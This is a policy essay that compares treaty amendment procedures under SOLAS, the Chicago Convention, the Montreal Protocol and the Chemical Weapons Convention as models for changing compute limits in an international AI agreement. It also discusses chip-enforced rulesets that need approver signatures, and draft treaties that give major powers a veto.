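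Negotiators could also adapt the tonnage test by measuring computing power instead of shipping. As with the Montreal Protocol's 1987 voting condition, a 50 per cent threshold for blocking an amendment might leave a major power without a veto. A 20 per cent threshold would protect more of the leading states but make it easier for any one of them to stop an urgent change. The parties would need an agreed count of chips, which is harder to produce than a register of ships.

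As with an adjustment, everyone would know in advance when a change would take effect. Engineers could use the acceptance period to write and test the new ruleset, and chip owners could finish or reschedule affected training runs.

Under Article VIII, a party that does nothing accepts the amendment, but an approver in a flexHEG system that does nothing withholds its signature. If the chips require that signature, tacit acceptance could change the law without changing what the chips enforce. The treaty would therefore have to oblige approvers to sign the new ruleset after the objection period if too few states had objected to block it. Alternatively, approvers could sign in advance a ruleset that chips would apply only from the agreed date, provided they could cancel it if enough states objected.

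The right to object would also do more damage in an AI treaty than it does in shipping. A state that rejects a fire-safety rule mainly endangers the people on its own ships, whereas a state that rejected a lower compute limit could train a model that endangered people everywhere. It would also face less pressure to accept the limit later. Ships need access to foreign ports, where officials can question their certificates, and this pressure may partly explain why states rarely object at the IMO. Data centres stay in one place, so the same pressure wouldn't apply to them. Denying an objector advanced chips could be a substitute, but it would have little effect on a state that makes its own.

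The IMO has also used a version of tacit acceptance that does not let individual states opt out of a change. Marciniak describes a 1992 protocol on liability for oil pollution, under which a two-thirds majority can change the limits on what shipowners must pay. Parties then have 18 months to object, and the change is blocked if a quarter of them do. Otherwise it takes effect after another 18 months and binds every party that has not left the protocol. States have used this procedure once, in 2000.

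A compute limit is more like these liability limits than like a specification for fire detectors, because it also works best when every party applies the same number. Under the 1992 procedure, states could still block a change collectively, but no state could exempt itself by objecting alone. That would keep the limit the same for all parties, but a state worried about being outvoted would lose the main advantage that SOLAS has over the Montreal Protocol.

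### Whether silence means agreement

The political case for tacit acceptance depends on treating silence as a decision, but critics cited by Abashidze say that a silent state may not have made one. States with small administrations find it hardest to follow amendments and object in time, and they may miss a deadline even when a change harms their interests.

Some of the evidence suggests that states rarely object because they are content with the amendments. Every party can take part in the committee's negotiations, and two thirds of those voting must approve the text. Finland's practice also shows that a government can object to gain time without appearing to oppose the amendment. Since objecting is this easy, more states would probably do it if many were unhappy with the results.

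Yet the states that use the right to object do not look like a cross-section of the membership. Marciniak's examples of states that objected or insisted on express consent are Finland, Norway, Estonia, Malta, the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica and Tunisia, none of which is among the world's poorest countries. This pattern fits the concern about capacity, though these are only examples, and poor states with few ships may have less reason to object. Governments also sometimes discover what an amendment requires only when they try to apply it. Marciniak notes that Brazil reported difficulties in putting the amended convention into practice after the first SOLAS amendments in 1981, as Colombia did with pollution rules in 1986.

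Richer states can fall behind too. Marciniak argues that Polish law requires the government to approve or ratify each amendment during the acceptance period, and that Poland should lodge a temporary objection, as Finland does, if it runs out of time. Marciniak concedes that Poland has not always followed this procedure. A state in that position is bound internationally by a rule that its own institutions have not properly approved, and it generally cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking it.

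Legislatures may be even less involved. The British government presented the collected amendments to Parliament in June 2026, five months after they had entered into force. Officials had known about them for much longer, because the committee had adopted the oldest in November 2022. Britain's failure to object could therefore reflect careful review by officials, but it does not show that Parliament had considered the changes.

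Some governments that stay silent at the IMO thus probably agree with an amendment, while others are indifferent or have missed it, and nobody can reliably tell which from the public record. That may be tolerable for lifeboat inspections, where a government that missed a change can usually adapt without much difficulty. Missing a change to an AI ruleset could be more serious, especially if it affected which models a country's hospitals or companies could run.

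Reviewing such a change would require people who understand chip security and AI training, and many governments employ few of them. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by paying for independent technical advice and having its secretariat send each party a plain-language account of the change. It could also treat silence as acceptance only for states with less computing power and require written answers from those with the most. The latter are the best equipped to review a ruleset, and their agreement matters most, but any one of them could then delay a change by not replying.

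## The case for common standards with notified differences: ICAO

In civil aviation, a government can depart from a common standard at any time and on its own judgement, provided it tells the others. Under SOLAS, by contrast, a government that misses the deadline for objecting to an amendment has to apply it. The aviation rules are set out in the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO. ICAO has 193 member states, and 36 of them sit on the Council that adopts its standards.

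### How the Council adopts a standard

Under Article 37, member states commit to working together to secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. To that end, ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices on subjects including air traffic control, pilots' licences, maps and log books. ICAO considers it necessary for all states to apply a standard in the same way, but only desirable for them to do so with a recommended practice.

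Article 54(l) of the Chicago Convention requires the ICAO Council to adopt international standards and recommended practices and publish them as annexes to the Convention. The article uses the word "Annexes" only "for convenience", and lawyers do not usually treat these documents as part of the treaty. They are therefore less binding than most technical annexes, including the SOLAS annex.

Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council, or 24 states, must approve an annex or amendment, which the Council then submits to all members. It takes effect after three months, or a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of member states register disapproval. Silence counts as acceptance, as it does in SOLAS. But a change is harder to block, because that takes 97 of the 193 member states, whereas just over a third of the parties can stop a SOLAS amendment. ICAO also has no equivalent of the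 SOLAS tonnage test, so the largest aviation powers could not block a standard by themselves. They have less need to, since any of them can file a difference. They are also likely to have a vote on the Council, because Article 50 requires adequate representation there for "the States of chief importance in air transport".

A recent proposal on air traffic flow management shows how the steps work together. Flow management spreads flights out to keep traffic within what airports and airspace can handle. According to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*, ICAO circulated proposals that year to make flow management a mandatory service by amending a set of related procedures and Annex 11, which covers air traffic services.

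| Step for the Annex 11 amendment | Who acts | Requirement or date |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | States and international organisations | Began in 2025 |
| Recommendation | Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's technical body | No fixed time |
| Adoption | Council | 24 of 36 votes |
| Notice of differences | States that will not change their rules | Within 60 days of adoption |
| Disapproval | All member states | 97 needed to block, within three months or longer |
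| Application | States that have not filed a difference | Target of November 2030 |

The Convention requires only a three-month wait after the Council submits an amendment to the members. The rest of the roughly five years leaves time for consultation, drafting and preparation by national authorities.

This procedure has let ICAO keep up with technology that the original drafters barely considered. The 1944 text has one short article on remotely piloted aircraft, but in 2025 the Council extended its safety-management standards to their operators without needing any legislature to ratify the change.

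Amending the Convention's own articles is much slower. Under Article 94, the Assembly, where every member has a vote, must approve an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and then at least two thirds of the members must ratify it. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), an official edition, lists several amendments that were not yet in force in January 2000. The Assembly had adopted two of them in 1989 and 1990, just to add four seats to the Air Navigation Commission and three to the Council.

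### Filing a difference

Under Article 38, a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds a standard impracticable to follow or considers different rules necessary. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days from adoption to give notice or say what it proposes to do. The Council then informs every other state of the difference. Article 38 gives ICAO no power to refuse a difference and sets no deadline for ending it.

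A difference thus affects only the state that files it, whereas a vote of disapproval under Article 90 counts towards blocking the amendment for everyone. The 60 days will normally end before the disapproval period does, so a state may have to decide whether to file a difference before it knows whether the amendment will be blocked.

States can also file differences when their own rules are stricter than the standard. ICAO's carbon-offsetting scheme, CORSIA, requires airlines to offset some of their emissions from international flights. The European Union applies its own emissions trading system to airlines of any nationality on the routes it covers. The notice that member states were to file, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes this difference as "more exacting" than ICAO's standard. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) covers the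 procedure, dating from March 2023, under which EU governments coordinate such notices.

### Where the freedom to differ ends

A state has the most freedom over flights within its own territory. Even there, Article 12 requires it to keep its flight rules uniform with ICAO's "to the greatest possible extent", which leaves some room to differ. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules of the air apply directly, and no state can substitute its own. Aircraft from many countries share that airspace and could collide if their crews followed different rules.

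Other limits depend on whether foreign authorities accept a state's certificates and licences. An airliner flying abroad needs a certificate of airworthiness, and its pilots need licences, normally from the state where the aircraft is registered. Article 33 obliges other members to recognise these documents only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of a relevant standard, Article 39 requires the certificate or licence to list every shortcoming. Article 40 then bars that aircraft or pilot from international flights except with the permission of each state they enter. If a country licensed pilots with poorer eyesight than the standard allows, they could fly domestic routes, but other countries could refuse to let them fly in.

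The Convention protects some existing equipment and staff from these consequences. For example, a new airworthiness standard does not affect an aircraft type if the manufacturer submits its prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. Article 3 excludes military, customs and police aircraft from the Convention altogether.

### What ICAO's audits have found

ICAO audits its members' systems for overseeing aviation safety. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, and the edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions for which it has shown satisfactory evidence. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the average rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, based on 159 states. It reached 69 per cent in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's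 *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*.

The score measures whether a state has the laws, staff and procedures to enforce standards, not how many standards it follows. States tend to do better at writing rules than at enforcing them. In 2024 they averaged 78.3 per cent on basic aviation legislation but 57.1 per cent on resolving safety problems.

Filing is a weak point. Article 38 requires every member to notify ICAO of its differences, but ICAO found that just over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting them. Four in five have difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the national manuals that airlines and pilots consult. Only 43 per cent of states used ICAO's online filing tool between 2022 and 2024. These figures cover procedures and tool use, so they don't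 show how many differences states have failed to report.

ICAO attributes the poor filing mostly to limited capacity. Many authorities lack qualified staff, and the standards can be so complicated that officials struggle to judge whether national rules comply. Some states' procedures leave out relevant government bodies or set unrealistic deadlines. Wealthier countries find the work difficult too. In July 2025, officials from 15 European states attended a workshop on practical problems with electronic filing, according to ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025).

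Unfiled differences make the whole record less reliable, because a state that complies fully and a state that has never checked can both have an empty entry. A conscientious state with fifty filed differences can look worse than a careless one with none. Foreign pilots may assume that a standard applies at an airport where it does not, and plan a flight around equipment or services that are missing. The limits in Articles 39 and 40 also become less effective, because officials who haven't noticed that their licensing rules fall short will not mark the shortcomings on a pilot's licence.

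Audits make up for some of this, since auditors can find problems that a government has not reported. ICAO had collected audit data from 187 members by mid-2026, and its 20 audits and follow-up activities in 2025 identified 2,862 deficiencies and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Audits also give governments a public benchmark, because anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* website. *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026. But among states that ICAO audited more than once over ten years, it counted 50 cases in which the score rose and 39 in which it fell.

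### The case for notified differences in AI rules

Governments could adopt common AI standards through this procedure without first agreeing on identical laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions it compared regulate the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea combine their definition with a numerical trigger. Under a treaty that required one uniform law, most of the others would have to rewrite their laws. If the treaty allowed notified differences, they could join with their existing laws and publish the points on which they fell short of the standards.

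A hesitant government would also give up little by joining, which helps explain why almost every country, including the United States and China, belongs to ICAO. A new AI organisation might likewise attract states that would never accept a Montreal-style adjustment. As members, they would take part in technical discussions, receive audits and have to explain any departures from the common standards.

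A public list of differences would be useful even if no state had to remove them. Suppose the common compute limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and one state gave notice that it would allow training runs of up to 10²⁶. Chips there would need a separate national ruleset. The notice would let other governments ask for an explanation, prepare for the more capable models or refuse to buy them. Notices would also show the treaty's technical body which standards states found hard to apply. Without a duty to give notice, governments might have to rely on leaks or intelligence to learn of such differences.

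Countries can also put pressure on a state without any vote at ICAO. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments oversee their airlines in line with ICAO standards. If a government fails, the agency can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the European Union has a similar rule. A country whose airlines want to serve these markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards, even though Article 38 allows it to notify differences. Governments can also act quickly on their own. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russia-bound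 airliner crashed shortly after take-off from there.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want to use the same kind of pressure for AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions (countries or other areas with their own regulators) instead of individual companies. It would check whether a jurisdiction had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. The proposal draws on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

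In one version, a certified jurisdiction would license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the training of any frontier model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Other countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions.

Under a stronger version of the proposal, a country could be certified only if its own law contained these trade restrictions. Governments often hesitate to punish a violator because each would rather leave it to others. Here, laws already in force would require the penalty, and a government would have to make a political effort to avoid imposing it. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a key state left, others might drop the requirement too.

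The proposal borrows more from ICAO's audits and its link to market access than from Article 38. Governments could choose how to implement a standard, but a jurisdiction that fell below the minimum would not qualify for certification. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) also cites ICAO as an example of an organisation that monitors jurisdictions, and says future rules might limit access to powerful AI in places that govern it inadequately.

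Later work raises doubts about what certification could establish. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that tests cannot yet give confident assurances that an AI system is safe. An auditor could confirm that a country required the agreed tests, but a model that passed them might still be dangerous. Aviation regulators have much better evidence about what makes an aircraft fail. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO and the IMO for combining common standards, accident investigation and audits, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already scores countries on some of the arrangements that jurisdictional certification would need, including international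 recognition of AI certification and whether market-access rules cover foreign AI services.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council largely share an interest in safe aviation, but that their interests in AI diverge more. Some might use audits to learn about rivals' most advanced companies. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave contact with companies to national regulators. This would make it easier to protect secrets, but the international organisation would depend more on what governments chose to show it.

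### Whether a compute limit can tolerate departures

Aviation can tolerate local differences from common standards because other states can keep a substandard aircraft out. One state's departure from a compute limit could endanger people everywhere, as could an objection under a treaty modelled on SOLAS. If the common limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and one state gave notice that it would allow 10²⁷, everyone would know about the higher limit, but the resulting model would be no safer. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and determined states can steal one, as Trager and colleagues point out. The model could therefore spread to countries that had kept to the limit, and they could not stop it at the border. Rivals might also respond by filing the same difference.

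Supporters of the ICAO model can reply that states can have a right to differ and still face consequences for using it. A state that set a higher limit could lose access to advanced chips. Ansari notes that Belfield has proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" for the most advanced AI chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Import restrictions could add pressure on states that make their own chips, because their AI companies would still want foreign customers.

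This reply is fairly convincing for states that buy their chips abroad and for companies that sell AI services internationally. It is weaker for a government that wants a powerful model for its military or intelligence services and does not care about exports. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, much as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft. They also concede that software is harder to control at borders than physical goods, so import bans would need better enforcement methods than governments have now.

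Negotiators could instead restrict the kinds of difference that states may file. The treaty could allow stricter limits and forbid looser ones. A state that applied a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when the common limit was 10²⁵ would not endanger anyone, just as the EU's stricter emissions rules do not undermine CORSIA's environmental aim. The treaty could also let states differ on reporting forms or licensing procedures, where variation would probably do less harm.

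The compute limit itself would then resemble ICAO's rules over the high seas, from which no state may depart. But states accepted those rules for airspace that belongs to none of them, while a compute limit would apply to data centres on their own territory. If the parties also kept ICAO's voting procedure, 24 states on a council of 36 could change the limit for everyone. A state outside the council could stop the change only by persuading a majority of all the parties to disapprove. It would have even less influence than under the Montreal Protocol, where every party can vote on an adjustment.

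## The case for express consent by every major power

None of these three procedures guarantees that a major power can block a change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties can outvote it. Under SOLAS and the Chicago Convention, it can exempt itself but usually cannot stop the others from adopting the change. Some researchers think this is too little protection when a rule may determine which country leads in AI, and that every major power should have to consent before the rule changes.

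Requiring express consent from every major power is stricter than ratification, which normally lets a state keep the old rule while the others adopt the new one. With this requirement, one major power's refusal would keep the old rule in place for everyone, so the same limit would always apply to every state and a major power would not need an opt-out. The proposals differ on how much say the other states should have.

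### Signatures from every approver

Aarne and Petrie would build the consent requirement into the chips. In their basic configuration, chips accept a new ruleset only after all of a small set of approvers (states or blocs) have signed it.

Each ruleset would expire after its update lifetime, for example three months. If the approvers could not agree on a new one in time, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, could sign an extension of the current ruleset.

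The main purpose of requiring every major power to sign is to prevent abuse. A majority that controlled the rules could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, perhaps because of an unrelated political dispute or to make the leading AI developer share its technology. The chips would enforce such a rule just as they would a safety rule. If every major power has to sign, a new restriction needs all of them to agree that the risk justifies it.

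The requirement also makes the agreement hard to abandon suddenly, because no state could rewrite the ruleset on its own chips. A state with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without guarantee processors, but the others would have time to respond. Aarne and Petrie think this could reassure a militarily strong country that is falling behind in AI. Without a lasting say over the technology, such a country might be tempted to use its military advantage before losing it.

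If rulesets did not expire, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter one and then be the only state still able to break it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed revising more often.

A larger set of approvers would protect better against abuse but would take longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key and act as a collective approver, which would give them a reason to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne also allow for updates that change the conditions for accepting later updates, so the approvers could add another member. But a country that became a leading AI power after the chips were made would need the consent of every rival.

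### Deadlock and hostage-taking

If the approvers failed to agree on a new ruleset and nobody could extend the current one, every flexHEG chip would lock down when the current ruleset expired. Any approver could then threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions, even on matters unrelated to AI. Extensions are meant to remove this threat, but an approver could abuse them by signing a stricter ruleset in public while secretly signing an extension of the looser one. It could then keep using the looser ruleset in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer one existed.

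The number of signatures needed for an extension determines whether cheating or a shutdown is the greater danger. With three approvers, requiring one signature lets any of them cheat alone, while requiring all three lets any of them shut down the whole system by refusing to sign. If two signatures are required, it takes two approvers to do either, but those two can make demands of the third.

Aarne and Petrie offer two technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could report which version they were running, although a state could evade this by claiming that some of its chips had been lost in transit and putting them in a hidden data centre. Alternatively, each approver's private key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions. The details of such a system are still an open research question.

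Withholding approval as leverage would be most dangerous if the approver had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything for its rivals, whose chips would then lock down while its own kept working. Even if extensions were available, it could veto the update that fixed the flaw.

A simple model by Aarne and Petrie shows why this matters for the agreement's survival. Each of two powers can keep to the agreement, which is worth 1, or secretly break it and restart the race. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a global catastrophe is worth 0. Let *c* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth *W* × (1 − *c*) × *p*, and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. If *W* is 1.5 and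 *c* is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below about 74 per cent.

If states only verify each other's activities, a victim of cheating can restart its own programme at once, so *p* should stay fairly close to 50 per cent. Under an enforced ruleset, a power that freed its own chips while its rivals' stayed restricted could build a much larger lead. At a *p* of 80 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08, slightly more than keeping it. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on an enforced ruleset, provided it addressed the risks that motivated it. In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe for everyone, which probably makes both kinds of agreement look more stable than they would be.

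### Alternatives to unanimity

The obvious alternative is to require *k* of *n* votes for each new ruleset. Some states, and perhaps large companies, could have several votes. A state could then block a change alone only if it held more than *n* − *k* votes. If a change needed seven of ten votes, four would be enough to block it, so the United States and China could each hold four and everyone else would share the remaining two. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on an arrangement like this, which would in effect restore the approver system. They add that some states might accept being outvoted, because a supermajority could also restrain a single state that was becoming too powerful.

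A baseline ruleset would make losing a vote less serious. A state that disliked a new ruleset could let the old one expire and carry on under the baseline, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. If the baseline also covered most ordinary uses of AI, the approvers might not need extensions. But it would be very hard to implement on early devices, and major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

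One could also accept the hostage problem and limit the damage by applying the approvers' veto only to chips used for research and development. Chips that serve finished models would run on a baseline ruleset that prevented their use for research. A refusal to sign would then stop frontier development without taking AI away from hospitals and businesses. People who think nobody should develop more powerful AI without every major power's agreement would see that halt as an advantage.

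Limits on what future rules can do could protect an outvoted state more directly, but a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states would be as hard to define for a chip as a ban on backdoors.

A ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive, is easier. The approvers could create one by not forcing updates, because owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom. Owners would never have to fear a new reporting duty, but nobody could make them install a security fix or obey a limit that new evidence showed was necessary. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet after a major AI incident. The first ruleset would ban all workloads above a moderate number of FLOP, and later ones would add exceptions for workloads known to be safe. Even then, the approvers could not lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

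### A council of two

Express consent does not depend on special chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires it, and would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Article III creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

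If inaction would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that the treaty covers, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not make clear whether a member could veto the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could reissue it after it lapsed.

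Article XIV applies the same principle to the treaty's main text. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, without ratification. Parties outside the Council may recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. The Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote. A country such as India or France could therefore become bound by a new obligation that it had no formal power to resist, unless it had gained a seat on the Council.

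Scher and colleagues defend this because it reflects where power over AI lies. They argue that the agreement would fail without the United States or China, and that changes can happen faster when fewer states have to approve them. They expect the Council to grow as other states gain leverage, and most countries to join the agreement because of the risks, the benefits on offer and, if necessary, sanctions.

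For countries outside the Council, though, the draft is further from express consent than the Montreal Protocol is. A party to the Protocol can vote on an adjustment, and an amendment does not bind it until it ratifies. Under the draft, a country outside the Council has only one real way to refuse a change, which is to withdraw with twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, along with equipment such as advanced chip-making machines. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to develop superintelligence. Many governments would probably ask for more influence before agreeing to these terms.

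The two powers could also veto more than changes to the rules. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, anywhere in the coalition, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site would need the Council's consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent verification with their own intelligence services.

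### Agreeing in advance on when to loosen a limit

If every major power has to agree before a limit is raised, the limit could outlast the danger it was meant to address. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for conditions the parties could use to decide when to raise it. As these "relaxation conditions" were met, the compute limit would loosen in stages, and meeting some of them might end the agreement.

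Existing treaties offer little guidance on when a whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer and found none that specified criteria for this. They mainly regulate how a state may leave before then. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, had a 15-year term with possible five-year extensions, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

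Finke rates seven options on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the actual risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep the limit in place. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition is met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty the parties keep and whether earlier treaties have used the approach successfully.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
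|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

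Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether AI had become safe enough, but a government might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the answer. They could instead require a technical achievement, such as a capable model that produced no harmful output under sustained attack by skilled testers. Finke considers none of these tests sufficient alone.

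Finke recommends combining several options. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the relaxation conditions. These would then need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

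Finke's plan keeps the major powers' consent but changes what happens without it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limit stays in force if the parties disagree, whereas under Finke's plan a party that wants to be free of the limit could reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke does suggest letting a subset of the parties approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely, but a major power outside that subset would then lose its veto.

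### A technical route with a right to object

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires strict consent for changes to its main text but has an easier route for technical changes. Under Article XV, an amendment is adopted only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. It takes effect for all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it.

The easier route covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including any change to the lists of controlled chemicals, but not changes to the definitions that relate only to challenge inspections. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General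 announces the approval.

If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, where all members have a vote. The Conference tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. An objection can delay a technical change but may not stop it. Scher and colleagues note that their draft could adopt similar language.

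States first used this route to change the Convention's lists of chemicals after the March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. That agent was not on Schedule 1, the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents, and Russia responded by proposing five groups of chemicals. Most of the dates come from two decisions of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty: *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

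| Step | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Executive Council | Recommended, 14 January 2019 | Not recommended, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revision | None | Fifth group dropped, 24 September 2019 |
| Adoption by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
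| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The objectors' names come from CBW Events, a website that follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy. It also reports that many delegations were content with Russia's first four groups but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for the list. Russia objected 85 days after the Council's recommendation, just before the objection period ended. Without an objection, the change could have entered into force in October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did.

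Canada complained of Russian "obstruction", according to Sanders-Zakre, while Russia suggested considering both proposals as a package. The four governments held consultations over the summer, and Russia dropped the disputed group. According to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, this allowed the Conference to adopt both proposals by consensus. Russia's objection had helped it secure the inclusion of two families of carbamates. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that the United States had researched these as weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized them.

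Supporters of express consent can point out that all 193 parties accepted the new list, including the country that had objected to half of it, and that Russia's withdrawal of the fifth group may have kept a poorly justified entry out of the treaty. But the Conference could also have put the original proposal to a vote, which gave Russia a reason to settle that it would have lacked with a veto. The threat of a vote was credible. McLeish reports that two days later the same Conference adopted the organisation's budget by 106 votes to 19, with Russia and China among those against. Neither left the treaty over it, which suggests that major powers will accept losing some votes, though a budget matters much less to them than a limit on their most advanced AI.

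### Who gains from a veto

A veto protects whatever rule is already in force. Suppose three approvers want compute limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit starts at 10²⁶, the most risk-tolerant approver can keep it there. If it starts at 10²⁴, the most cautious approver can prevent any increase. Aarne and Petrie concede that requiring every signature lets the most risk-tolerant approver determine how much risk the system accepts, and that adding approvers tends to make this worse. Scher and colleagues see a benefit in starting low, because either power could resist pressure to relax the limit.

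A low starting limit helps less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Every approver would have to agree to lower the limit. Their draft tries to slow this by restricting research on better algorithms, but such research is much harder to monitor than large collections of chips. The Director-General's emergency power would help for thirty days, after which one veto would restore the looser limit.

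Expiry can give the cautious approvers some power. If the two who wanted a limit below 10²⁶ could refuse to extend the current ruleset, the third would have to negotiate or see its chips fall back to the baseline. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people would welcome this leverage as a way to obtain safer rules or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. Requiring a majority for extensions seems a reasonable compromise, because no single approver could then shut down the system or keep an outdated ruleset running. A power that expected to be in the minority would still be hard to persuade. If the approvers were the United States, China and a European bloc, for example, China might fear that the other two would use the threat of expiry against it, and might demand that its signature alone be enough for an extension.

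## Whether these procedures are fast enough for AI

Suppose an AI treaty sets a compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and its parties want to lower it to 10²⁴ because better algorithms have made smaller training runs dangerous. A state formally proposes the change on 1 January 2027, the parties agree at the first opportunity, and too few object to block it. The new limit could take effect after three months or three and a half years, depending on which existing procedure the treaty's drafters copied.

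### The shortest legal timetable

| Procedure | Waiting periods | Minimum | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | 3 months for states to disapprove | 3 months | April 2027 |
| Technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days for objections, then 180 days | 9 months | Late September 2027 |
| Montreal adjustment | 6 months' notice, then 6 months after the depositary's notice | 12 months | January 2028 |
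| SOLAS amendment | 6 months' circulation, 12 months for acceptance, then 6 months | 24 months | January 2029 |
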